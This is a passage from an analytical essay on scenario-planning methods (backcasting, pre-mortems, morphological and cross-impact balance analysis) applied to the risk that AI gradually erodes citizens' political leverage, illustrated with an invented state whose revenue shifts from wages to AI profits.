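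This episode supports both sides of the 2001 dispute. The team's three reasons make very high emissions unlikely, not impossible, so the choice of which scenarios to keep depended on a judgment about probability. If RCP8.5 had carried a label such as "unlikely" from the start, fewer people might have mistaken it for the default. But one of the three reasons was climate policy, so any probability experts had assigned in 2001 would partly have been a forecast of how governments would respond to their warnings.

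That kind of response can make the reasoning circular, as *Global-Change Scenarios* had pointed out. Someone building a sea wall may reasonably ignore the most extreme emissions if governments are likely to prevent them, but someone deciding whether to cut emissions can't, because they would be concluding that cuts are unnecessary by assuming that governments will make them. In the case of gradual disempowerment, a treasury may leave citizens' total loss of leverage out of its pension forecasts because it expects them to resist in time. If a parliament leaves it out for the same reason and then decides that citizens need no new protection, it has only assumed that they will be able to resist without it.

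### Planning without agreed odds

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners not to wait for agreed probabilities. Defence planners may disagree about the odds of a war over Taiwan, but they prepare for one anyway. Sarma and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI, by choosing futures that are plausible and consequential and that require preparation. This advice is sensible when experts may still disagree by the time a decision is due, but it is less clear how a planner could follow it without using any probabilities.

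The first difficulty is choosing which futures to list. A writer can make almost any scenario consequential and demanding by giving it a worse ending, so only the plausibility requirement keeps the list short, and only if it sets a minimum probability. Defence planners already apply such a minimum informally, since they don't prepare equally for an attack by every country that has an army.

Dividing a budget is harder. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that planners can justify almost any spending if they compare only the cost of preparing with the cost of a catastrophe. They therefore favour investments that help in many futures, such as technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. But suppose a treasury can afford only one of two equally expensive measures. It worries about three futures: citizens gradually lose leverage, AI companies move abroad, or mass unemployment arrives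 suddenly. Training officials to check AI decisions would prevent 100 million in harm in each future. A legal guarantee of citizens' influence would prevent 300 million in the first and nothing in the other two.

The guarantee has the higher expected benefit only if gradual loss is more likely than the average of the other two futures. If all three are equally likely, the two measures have equal expected benefit. A planner who picks the training because it helps in all three futures has either judged gradual loss to be less likely than that average or chosen the safer option. The planner needs a rough view of which futures are more likely, but not an agreed percentage for each.

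Lempert and colleagues' approach further reduces the need for agreement. If the guarantee costs 6 million and would prevent 300 million in harm, it is worth buying whenever the chance of gradual loss exceeds 2%. An official who puts that chance at 5% and one who puts it at 40% can both vote for it. If a third puts it at 1%, they know they need to argue about whether the chance exceeds 2%. The calculation assumes that the guarantee works. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that a planner can learn little from a 20% forecast of some event about whether acting would change the odds. The calculation also assigns a monetary value to citizens' influence, which someone who regards year 20 as a success would set at zero.

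RAND's advice is therefore a sound argument against waiting for consensus, but not for doing without probabilities. Some forecasters want to combine scenarios and probabilities. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, which describes a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, recommends feeding forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into scenarios and revising the scenarios when a result is surprising.

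### When readers turn a scenario into a forecast

If authors don't make their probabilities clear, readers will supply their own. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings" about its date. They explained that 2027 had been their mode (the single most likely year) for AGI, not their median (the date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving).

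The most likely year for an event can be much earlier than the median year. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030, and there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives after 2027. The full story in *AI 2027*, with its particular companies, thefts and negotiations, is far less likely than AGI arriving in 2027. Someone who says in 2028 that the scenario "failed" could mean that the details were wrong, that the most likely year passed, or that the whole forecast was too early. Only the last would be a serious criticism of the scenario's timeline, and one missed year would be weak evidence for it.

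The authors contributed to readers' confusion by putting the date in the title and calling the work a "scenario forecast", though they also said that it showed one of many possible futures. Even specialists can blur the distinction. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's timeline moved from about 2027 to about 2030, without saying whether those years are modes or medians. Comparing an old mode with a new median would exaggerate the change.

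A disclaimer may not stop readers from treating scenarios as forecasts. The UK's Government Office for Science says in *AI Scenarios 2030* that its scenarios are "not predictions", but it hopes departments will use them as a "shared baseline". Officials who plan from a baseline are treating it much like a forecast.

A scenario of gradual loss is even easier to misread, because it has no arrival date and so no modal or median date to report. The tax-base case could instead include a probability for a measurable part of the scenario, such as a 30% chance that labour taxes supply less than 40% of revenue in year 12. Readers would then know how seriously to take the trend, but not how likely it is to make citizens lose their influence.

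## Working backwards from an imagined loss of human influence

Backcasting is a way to work out what would have to happen before a loss of human influence, even when an analyst can't say how likely that loss is. The analyst starts from a stated end-state, the condition of the world at a scenario's horizon, and works backwards to the conditions and steps that would produce it.

### From desired futures to feared ones

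Backcasting comes from energy policy. Wilson, Tansey and Leroy recount in *Integrated Backcasting* that after the oil shocks of the 1970s, researchers analysed the feasibility of desirable energy futures described by experts. John Robinson named the approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed setting policy goals first and then working out how to meet them. In *Futures under glass* (1990), he proposed using it to study changes over 20 to 100 years. Karl Dreborg argued in 1996 that backcasting is most useful for complex problems to which present trends contribute, because a forecast would mostly extend those trends. Gradual disempowerment fits that description, though its end-state is one to avoid.

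When people want the imagined future, they will try to carry out its steps, and they can assign any step that nobody has taken on. In the tax-base case, nobody is trying to make citizens powerless, so each step needs its own motive, such as a minister's wish for shorter queues. A step without a motive is a gap in the argument. Opposition is also harder to leave out, because here it is a safeguard against the outcome rather than an obstacle to a goal.

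One workable route is enough to show that people can reach a goal, but preventing a loss of human influence means blocking every route to it. Breaking any one necessary step is enough to block a route.

Threatcasting is a variant designed for dangers. The futurist Brian David Johnson developed it and now teaches it at Arizona State University. Participants imagine a particular person in a particular place facing a threat about ten years ahead, then work backwards. They separate "gates", which are actions that defenders can take, from "flags", which are developments outside the defenders' control that suggest the threat is getting closer. In the tax-base case, training officials is a gate and the falling price of AI is a flag. Focusing on one person's experience suits a hacked hospital better than a slow trend. For example, a group could picture a claimant in 2050 who appeals against a benefit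 ruling and finds no official with the authority to change it. That scene shows an effect of the loss of human influence, but participants would still have to work out how the loss happened.

### A backcast from 2050

Suppose year 0 of the tax-base case is 2030 and year 20 is 2050. The analyst begins by describing the end-state in observable terms, because "citizens have lost their leverage" is too vague. In this end-state, labour taxes supply 20% of revenue, three governments in a row have won elections by promising to change the budget and then passed the AI system's draft almost unaltered, and officials who tried to write a budget without the system couldn't finish it. The description omits "permanent" because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

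Next, the analyst lists conditions that might be necessary for this end-state and tests each by imagining the end-state without it. "AI does nearly all paid work" fails the test, since the state could get most of its revenue from AI profits while many people still worked in lightly taxed jobs. For each of the four conditions that pass, the analyst looks for a precursor (an earlier development that would lead to it), estimates a date, and marks the last point at which people could still reverse course. All the dates below are assumptions.

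| Condition in 2050 | Precursor | Last reversible point |
|---|---|---|
| The state can't afford to lose the AI companies | Taxes on AI profits become the fastest-growing source of revenue (2031) | 2040 |
| Officials can't judge claims or write a budget without AI | The benefit office stops hiring case officers (2037) | 2045 |
| No law lets citizens insist on a human decision | Unions ask for such a law and parliament postpones it (2033) | 2037 |
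| Parties can't win without AI companies' money | AI companies become the largest political donors (2039) | The 2042 election |

The dates in the last column rest on several assumptions. If taxes on AI profits start from zero and rise by 2 percentage points a year, they reach 20% of revenue in 2040. The analyst assumes that the state could borrow enough to survive losing up to that share. The date for the officials assumes that a tenth of the remaining case officers leave each year after 2037, and that training replacements requires at least 40% of the original staff. The share left after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, which is 43% in 2045 and 39% in 2046, so 2045 is the last reversible year. If 15% left each year, it would be 2042. The date for the law is 2037 because a strike can still stop benefit payments until then.

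In principle, the government has until 2045, because the end-state requires all four conditions and preventing any one of them is enough. But retraining officials in 2045 would require a willing government, and since 2042 no party has been able to win without the AI companies' money. If those companies oppose retraining, the practical deadline is 2042. The last reversible point therefore depends on whether the repair is technically feasible and on who still has the power and motive to act. The legal guarantee, probably the cheapest of the four remedies, is available only until 2037.

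The final step is to compare the precursors with the present. Labour taxes already supply only just over half of the European Union's revenue, a level the invented state doesn't reach until after 2034. If a low share were enough to weaken citizens, many Europeans would already have less leverage than the invented state's citizens have in 2030. Europe makes up much of the difference with consumption taxes, which still depend on people having money to spend. The comparison suggests that an analyst should watch what replaces labour taxes more closely than the labour-tax share itself. It also suggests checking the hiring of case officers in real benefit offices, because it's easy to observe and comes years before the loss.

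### Imagining that a plan has failed

The pre-mortem resembles backcasting but is quicker, and it produces a list of reasons for failure instead of a dated chain of events. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes it as a way to draw out doubts that people keep to themselves. After a briefing on a plan, the leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons independently. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one session, about software for military air-campaign planners, a man who had been silent through the long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a shortcut that they had been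 reluctant to mention.

In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) apply the technique to national security strategy and also have participants judge which of the failures are at all likely. That step matters for a subject like AI, where a group can easily list many conceivable disasters.

Suppose the benefit office in the tax-base case holds a pre-mortem in 2036, before it hands its rulings to AI. Staff would probably think of wrong rulings, leaked data and angry claimants. They would be less likely to list citizens' loss of leverage, because the project could meet all its targets and still contribute to that loss. Every office in the state could hold an honest pre-mortem and miss it. To get staff to consider it, the session's leader would have to announce a different kind of failure, in which the system works well but by 2050 voters can't change its decisions.

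Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that people who picture an outcome as already settled become 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But as Collins notes in *The premortem*, the experiment found that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Mitchell and colleagues didn't assess the quality of those reasons, so the experiment doesn't support Klein's word "correctly".

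Klein's summary also emphasises looking back, whereas Collins describes a contrast between certain and uncertain outcomes. An exercise can use one feature without the other. An analyst could tell officials that citizens will definitely lose their leverage by 2050, which is certain but still in the future. Or the officials could imagine themselves in 2050, looking back without knowing whether the loss had happened. If certainty produces the extra reasons, the leader's statement that the plan has failed matters more than having the officials imagine themselves in 2050.

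Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed (a pre-mortem) lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After students also proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Veinott and colleagues attributed the results to both the certainty of the imagined failure and the focus on failure.

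In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) help separate those two explanations. They showed a small sample of 53 students a university's plan for getting everyone to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the rest, the control group, did an unrelated task. The first two groups both imagined a certain outcome and viewed the plan from the future, but only the failure group's confidence differed from the control group's. Certainty and hindsight therefore can't explain the fall in confidence by themselves, although they might still explain the longer lists.

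Lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident to begin with. The best evidence on quality that Collins reports comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), who gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams, a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. After 45 minutes, teams using a pre-mortem had found significantly more risks that a panel rated as both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at spotting rare, severe risks that planners had missed in the real project behind the exercise. That second comparison relied on knowing what happened in the real project, and there is no such record for gradual disempowerment. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 real pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and was similarly positive, but its report recommends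 a best practice, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

Finding a risk doesn't mean that anyone will act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that found an average of 17.8 reasons why their games might fail. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, but few teams scaled back their designs. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies, conducted with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, of 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less overconfident, but it also made them blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, and they did no more than others to improve their results.

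The people studied were mostly individuals thinking about personal goals, so the finding may not carry over to governments. If it does, Treasury officials imagining 2050 could blame AI companies and foreign competition while overlooking their own decision to stop hiring case officers. A simple precaution is to require the group to name at least one cause that it controls.

### Pathways and barriers

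Safety engineers have long broken accidents into chains of causes and looked for places to interrupt them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies this method to gradual loss of control. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is people losing autonomy. In a fuller version of this chain, widespread use of AI pushes people out of viable jobs until they can't afford basic needs. Chin concludes that intervening at the start is difficult because people largely want capable AI. Most measures would have to come later, in how society adopts AI and how it provides for people.

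That conclusion is useful, but Chin's chain depends on poverty, and the tax-base case doesn't. A generous state dividend would break Chin's chain, but citizens would still lose their leverage. Chin acknowledges that each pathway is only one scenario and assigns no probabilities. The historical parallel is also weak. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from US share values before prices rebounded, all in under half an hour. Such trading had spread for years beforehand, so the case does illustrate a slow build-up, but a loss that reverses within minutes is poor evidence about one that may never reverse.

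*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a four-step sequence that fits the tax-base case better. In it, people transfer important decisions to AI, their meaningful influence erodes, realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence and has its own barriers, such as the right to overrule a system, the option of replacing it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Proof that a benefit office has automated its rulings supports only the first step. In the 2050 backcast, the third step depends on an invented rate of staff departures.

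The paper calls this failure-mode analysis but distinguishes it from the standard engineering procedure, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and often multiply the scores to set priorities. The paper gives no such scores. That seems right, because engineers can estimate how often brakes fail from data on thousands of brakes, but any frequency score for a society's loss of influence would be a guess.

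It does make one point about probability that is easy to miss:

P(permanent loss) = P(permanent loss with a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without one)

An analyst who studies only disasters assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the second term is zero. Gradual disempowerment mostly belongs in that term, though the equation doesn't show that the term is large.

### How much a backcast proves

The 2050 backcast describes one set of conditions that would be sufficient for citizens to lose their leverage, if its assumptions hold, but it gives no reason to expect those conditions. An analyst can always find some path to an end-state by assuming whatever the path needs, so the existence of a path is weak evidence of danger. Failing to find a plausible path is more informative. If nobody could give a plausible reason for parliament to refuse a legal guarantee in 2033, the gradual account would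 be harder to defend.

If a backcast's end-state is vague, the backcast will be vague too. Suppose the invented state kept a small team that could write a budget by hand, but every government ignored its work. The state would not meet the definition of the end-state, even though the team would give its citizens no more say. An analyst could fix this by dropping the requirement about officials and defining the loss only by what elections can change. But that would move the last reversible point on paper from 2045 to 2042, so much of the date's apparent precision comes from the choice of definition.

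Assuming the outcome may also make it seem more likely. Fischhoff (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, found that people who were told how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely all along. This happened even when the report was false, and people were largely unaware that it had influenced their judgment. The effect may be weaker for backcasters, who know their ending is imaginary. But they also spend much longer explaining it, so the imagined 2050 may come to feel almost inevitable. It is better to ask participants for their estimate of the odds before the exercise begins.

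A common reply is to run several independent backcasts and look for shared precursors. Kok and colleagues (2011) did something close to this in workshops on Europe's water, where participants built four backcasts, each set in a different exploratory scenario. An analyst could run the tax-base case twice, once for a state with strong courts and once for a state that already ignores its voters. If officials lose their skills before 2050 in both, that precursor deserves more attention than one that matters in only one of them. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises mapping the range of possible futures before choosing a desired one, so that the choice isn't just a projection of the present. The same advice applies to choosing a feared future, because analysts can easily project a current worry onto a later date.

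Several backcasts from the same ending don't fully solve the problem of bias, because every team is still explaining a loss. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, argue from three experiments that explaining any plausible alternative outcome, not just the opposite one, prompts people to imagine further alternatives and reduces bias. Some teams should therefore work backwards from a 2050 in which AI profits fund the state and citizens still change its budget.

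Comparing futures with and without the loss also shows which shared precursors are evidence that it is coming. Suppose an analyst gives the loss a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. AI drafting most tax assessments might occur in 90% of the futures that end in loss and 80% of those that don't. Observing it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, which raises the chance only to 22%. If the benefit office stops hiring case officers in 60% of the futures with a loss and 10% of those without, observing that multiplies the odds by six and raises the chance to 60%. Teams that considered only futures with a loss would have ranked the tax assessments higher, because they appear in more of those futures.

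The percentages are still judgments, and the teams may be less independent than they look. If they have all read Kulveit and colleagues, they may find the same precursors because they learned them from that paper. Agreement would be stronger evidence if one of the teams thought the whole argument was wrong.

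## Generating futures by combination: morphological and cross-impact analysis

Morphological analysis starts with a set of variables, whereas narrative scenarios and backcasts start with a future somebody has already thought of. An analyst lists every combination of the variables' values, including combinations nobody would have proposed, and then removes the ones that can't happen. Cross-impact analysis starts from the same list but tests each combination by adding up scores for how strongly the variables influence one another.

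### Listing every combination

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to look for new kinds of jet engine. Tom Ritchey later adapted it, with software, to policy problems that are hard to quantify. His version is called general morphological analysis.

The analyst first chooses descriptors, which are variables that can each take one of a few states. For the tax-base case, they might be these:

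| Main source of revenue | Decisions officials delegate to AI | Citizens' leverage | Who does paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Few | Strong | Most adults |
| AI profits | Most | Weak | Few adults |

Taking one state from each column gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The analyst then compares the states two at a time and rules out pairs that can't coexist. Wages can hardly supply most of the revenue if few adults earn them, so the analyst removes the four combinations that contain that pair, leaving twelve.

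Suppose the analyst also finds the gradual disempowerment argument convincing and strikes out the pair "AI profits" and "strong leverage". This removes four more combinations, leaving citizens with weak leverage in every remaining future where AI profits fund the state. That pattern follows from the analyst's own assumption, though a reader could mistake it for a result. The analyst should therefore give a written reason for each pair struck out, stating whether it is arithmetically impossible or only conflicts with a particular theory of politics.

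Comparing pairs of states keeps the work manageable. Four descriptors with four states each produce 256 combinations but only 96 pairs, and the gap widens quickly as the analyst adds descriptors. But comparing pairs can miss conflicts that arise only when three states are combined. A government can combine any two of low taxes, a generous dividend and no borrowing, but probably not all three.

Many scenario teams use a simpler method in which they pick two critical uncertainties (factors that are very influential and very hard to predict), draw them as crossed axes, and write a story for each of the four boxes. If a team chose revenue and delegation as its axes, the writer of each story would have to decide how much leverage citizens keep, and readers would see only that choice. In the morphological table, leverage has its own column, so both strong and weak citizen leverage appear with every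 mix of revenue and delegation.

The four boxes have one big advantage in that people can remember four futures, while nobody can usefully discuss 500. Users of morphological analysis therefore have to shorten their list a second time, which requires much of the judgment they hoped to avoid.

### Two sets of AI scenarios

In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined morphological analysis with workshops, drawing on more than 70 experts. It chose five critical uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and defined two plausible extremes for each in 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

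The vote removed eight futures that had passed the consistency test. Voting for diversity makes sense if the aim is to broaden policymakers' thinking, but a future's absence from the final five is then no evidence against it. Futures with slow change may do badly because a future in which little has visibly happened by 2030 can look uninformative.

In the 2026 update, GO-Science separated labour displacement from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. Six axes with two values each would give 64 combinations, and the update's five-point scales would give 5⁶ = 15,625. Citizens' influence isn't one of the six axes, and GO-Science acknowledges that they don't explicitly focus on societal impacts. It also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will lead to more adoption, although laws, distrust or organisational habits could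 prevent that. A morphological table should keep the combination of high capability and low adoption, particularly for readers who want to know whether institutions can slow a trend.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) completed in April 2025, began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where billions in investment go. CFG cut these to nine by looking for factors that were as causally independent as possible, setting aside those it considered too far "upstream" (causes of the others) or "downstream" (effects of them). The nine include whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether the US and China are in an escalating race, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have signed a binding safety agreement. Each is a yes-or-no question, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

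CFG then examined pairs and triplets and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four exclusions:

| What CFG removed | Its reason |
|---|---|
| A US–China race without automated AI research | Governments would be unlikely to make AI a security priority |
| No reliable way to align very capable AI, without automated AI research | Alignment matters less if AI stays weaker |
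| One developer a year ahead of all others, with a narrow US lead over China and no international agreement | The two leads contradict each other |
| Powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download) without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse matter more for policy |

Applied together, these exclusions would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes by similarity and relevance to decisions, then turned those into five scenarios with alternative endings. If there were no other exclusions, grouping reduced the number of possibilities by a far larger factor than removing inconsistent combinations did.

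Only some of the exclusions are about what is possible. CFG writes that it dropped open-weight models without misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The third exclusion depends on CFG's unstated assumption that the front-runner is American. A Chinese developer two years ahead of everyone would fit both definitions as worded.

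### Society as an effect of technology

The factors that CFG set aside as downstream included rapid AI uptake and job loss. It defined job loss as US unemployment at least 5 percentage points above the baseline, and reasoned that this depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which the parameter for automated research partly captures. Leaving job loss out avoids counting autonomy twice.

But it also treats social outcomes as effects of the technology. If AI's autonomy largely determines job loss, two countries with the same AI should end up in much the same position, and no combination can show one of them protecting its citizens better. In the tax-base case, an analyst would mainly want to explore that difference. CFG's longer list included public backlash, but as an upstream factor that might slow AI development. None of the nine core parameters describes how a country governs itself.

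Yes-or-no parameters also suit treaties better than gradual trends. Suppose the parameter in the tax-base case is whether wages supply less than half of revenue. The answer would change from no to yes in year 6, when the share falls from 50% to 48%, and stay yes as the share fell to 20%. This coding would make a two-point drop look like a turning point and hide most of the decline.

CFG's set does contain one slower future, a variant of its arms-race scenario. The first version of that scenario assumed that competition would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that countries might avoid a direct clash and settle into lasting polarisation, and CFG published both endings. No core parameter separates the two, so the 512 combinations alone couldn't have produced the distinction.

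### An earlier survey that named structural risk

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, had already included structural risk in a morphological table. They chose 14 dimensions, such as the speed of AI progress and the strength of international governance, with three or four possible conditions each. They count 47 conditions, but their list has 46, which matches their total of 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. They collected 79 survey responses on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much impact it would have, rather than having a small group debate pairs of conditions. They then averaged the ratings for each pair and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four scenarios.

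Kilian and colleagues estimated the likelihood of each pair of conditions by averaging the two conditions' ratings, which doesn't give the chance of both occurring. Respondents rated human-level AI at 51% and a rapid, competitive transition to advanced AI at 55%, so the pair got 53%. By the conjunction rule, the chance of both can't exceed 51%. The step meant to remove contradictions also seems to have done little. They report 1,120 pairs left after it, but 46 conditions form only 1,035 distinct pairs.

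The table lists misuse, failures and structural risk as the three possible dominant risks. Structural risk scored 61% for likelihood and 58 out of 100 for impact, against 74% and 68 for failures. It became the dominant risk in one scenario, "Accelerating Change", in which technology companies gain power over states and institutions can't keep up. Making respondents treat the three as alternatives is awkward if Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right that structure also contributes to accidents and misuse.

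The ratings also made slow, high-impact futures harder to represent. Respondents gave a fast transition an impact of 88 and a slow one 20, and because the algorithm grouped pairs by their scores, the slow transition went almost automatically into the low-impact scenario. Yet Kilian and colleagues warn in their discussion that constant small nudges from recommendation algorithms could, over generations, erode people's capacity to decide. None of the four scenarios is built around a slow change with such a large impact.

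### Scoring influences

A strike-out treats each pair as either possible or impossible, but few social influences are that strong. For example, a government that lives on AI profits might become less attentive to its citizens, but it would not be certain to neglect them. Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward introduced cross-impact analysis in 1968 to handle such partial influences. They asked experts how one development would affect another and calculated the combined effect. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed a simpler variant, cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), in 2001 and published it in detail in 2006.

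Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the procedure:

1. Experts score how strongly each state of one descriptor promotes or restricts each state of every other, usually from −3 (strongly restricts) to +3 (strongly promotes).
2. For a given combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the chosen states of the other descriptors.
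3. The analyst keeps the combination only if every chosen state scores at least as high as its rivals. Ties count as a pass.

In symbols, let *z* be a combination, *zᵢ* the state it gives descriptor *i*, and *Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)* the influence of that state on state *l* of descriptor *j*. The score of state *l* is

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

and *z* is consistent if θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every descriptor *j* and every state *l*.

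In Weimer-Jehle's example, each of five acquaintances approves of a statement, rejects it or doesn't care. Of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of opinions, two are consistent. In one, nobody cares. In the other, Nancy and Max approve while Tom, Ray and Helen reject the statement. Tom and Ray have no direct influence on each other, yet they agree in both. The sums capture such indirect effects, which an analyst looking at one pair at a time would probably overlook.

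### The tax-base case in eight combinations

Three descriptors are enough to illustrate the method for a slow loss of influence. Revenue comes mainly from wages (T1) or AI profits (T2), delegation to AI is limited (D1) or extensive (D2), and citizens' leverage is strong (V1) or weak (V2). The scores below are invented and are for the first state of each descriptor. The second state gets the same score with the opposite sign, so whatever helps one state hurts the other equally.

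| Influence of | On T1 | On D1 | On V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (wages) | – | +1 | +2 |
| T2 (AI profits) | – | −1 | −2 |
| D1 (limited delegation) | +1 | – | +1 |
| D2 (extensive delegation) | −2 | – | −1 |
| V1 (strong leverage) | +1 | +2 | – |
| V2 (weak leverage) | 0 | −1 | – |

Consider T2-D1-V1, the future in which AI profits fund the state but officials still make most decisions and citizens keep their leverage. T1 receives +1 from D1 and +1 from V1, a total of +2, so T2 scores −2 and loses. V1 receives −2 from T2 and +1 from D1, a total of −1, so it loses to V2. The combination fails twice. The same sums for all eight combinations give:

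| Combination | T1 scores | D1 scores | V1 scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1-D1-V1 | +2 | +3 | +3 | Survives |
| T1-D1-V2 | +1 | 0 | +3 | V2 loses |
| T1-D2-V1 | −1 | +3 | +1 | T1 and D2 lose |
| T1-D2-V2 | −2 | 0 | +1 | T1 and V2 lose |
| T2-D1-V1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | T2 and V1 lose |
| T2-D1-V2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | T2 and D1 lose |
| T2-D2-V1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | D2 and V1 lose |
| T2-D2-V2 | −2 | −2 | −3 | Survives |

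Only the two extremes remain. A reader might take this as strong support for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, since citizens are weak in the only stable future with AI profits.

A second analyst disagrees about three scores, each by one point. She thinks firms will automate whatever officials and voters do, so limited delegation and strong citizens do nothing to keep revenue on wages. She also thinks AI profits weaken citizens only mildly, because courts and elections still work. Her table has three changes, in bold:

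| Influence of | On T1 | On D1 | On V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (wages) | – | +1 | +2 |
| T2 (AI profits) | – | −1 | **−1** |
| D1 (limited delegation) | **0** | – | +1 |
| D2 (extensive delegation) | −2 | – | −1 |
| V1 (strong leverage) | **0** | +2 | – |
| V2 (weak leverage) | 0 | −1 | – |

Now T2-D1-V1 survives too. Its sums are 0 for T1, +1 for D1 and 0 for V1, so it ties on revenue and leverage. Weimer-Jehle calls a scenario that survives with a tie "marginal". T1-D1-V1 is now marginal too, because T1's score has dropped to 0. T2-D2-V2 survives without a tie.

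Two reasonable experts could easily differ by a point on a seven-point scale, so the first table is weak evidence that citizens can't keep their leverage. Six scores affect whether T2-D1-V1 survives, and lowering each by a point, leaving it alone or raising it by a point gives 3⁶ = 729 possible tables. Both extremes survive in all 729, but T2-D1-V1 survives in only 24, so the first table is still some evidence.

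But the first table has a larger fault than any single score, because it leaves out the price of AI, which depends mostly on events outside the country. One of Weimer-Jehle's ways to repair an inconsistent combination is to change the descriptor with the largest misfit and recalculate until no inconsistency remains. With the first set of scores, this turns T2-D1-V1 into T1-D1-V1, so the state goes back to relying on wages for revenue, which is hard to believe if AI is still cheaper than workers.

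Suppose the first analyst adds a descriptor for that price, gives cheap AI a score of −3 on T1 and no effect on the others, and keeps all the original scores. When AI is cheap, wages can no longer fund the state and T2-D2-V2 is the only survivor. T2-D1-V1 now fails in just one place, citizens' leverage, and changing the influence of AI profits on leverage from −2 to −1 is enough to save it. It survives in 192 of the 729 tables instead of 24. The omitted cause mattered more than most one-point errors would have. (These counts aren't probabilities, because nothing makes the 729 tables equally likely.)

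The analysts can now concentrate on scoring how much a government's dependence on AI profits weakens its citizens. The history of rentier states is relevant to that score.

### Stable futures and long transitions

A combination is consistent if its parts support each other. T1-D2-V1, in which officials have already delegated a great deal but wages still fund the state and citizens are still strong, is inconsistent under both sets of scores. Yet the tax-base case passes through something like it in its first few years, when a strike or a new law could do the most good. An analyst who discarded every inconsistent combination would therefore leave out the period in which people can still act.

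For slow risks, it is safer to read "inconsistent" as "unlikely to last", because the algorithm doesn't show how long an inconsistent combination could persist, and 15 years is long enough to matter. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) extends CIB to sequences of periods and adds random shocks to the scores. The paper describes this use as expert judgment on "a thin cross-impact scaffold", which seems true of the whole method.

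### A test on climate scenarios

The best-known test of the method used the emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000 and described as equally sound. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored the four main storylines with CIB and found that they varied widely in internal consistency. The IPCC's set underrepresented storylines about highly carbon-intensive development.

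In *Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer describes an earlier version of the analysis, from her doctoral thesis, and adds a sensitivity test. Some carbon-intensive futures, with emissions possibly higher than any the IPCC had discussed, were perfectly consistent and remained so when she changed the underlying judgments. Scenarios in the IPCC's lowest-emission group became much more consistent when she gave environmental policy more influence. She interpreted the inconsistent scenarios as unstable transitions rather than long-term trends.

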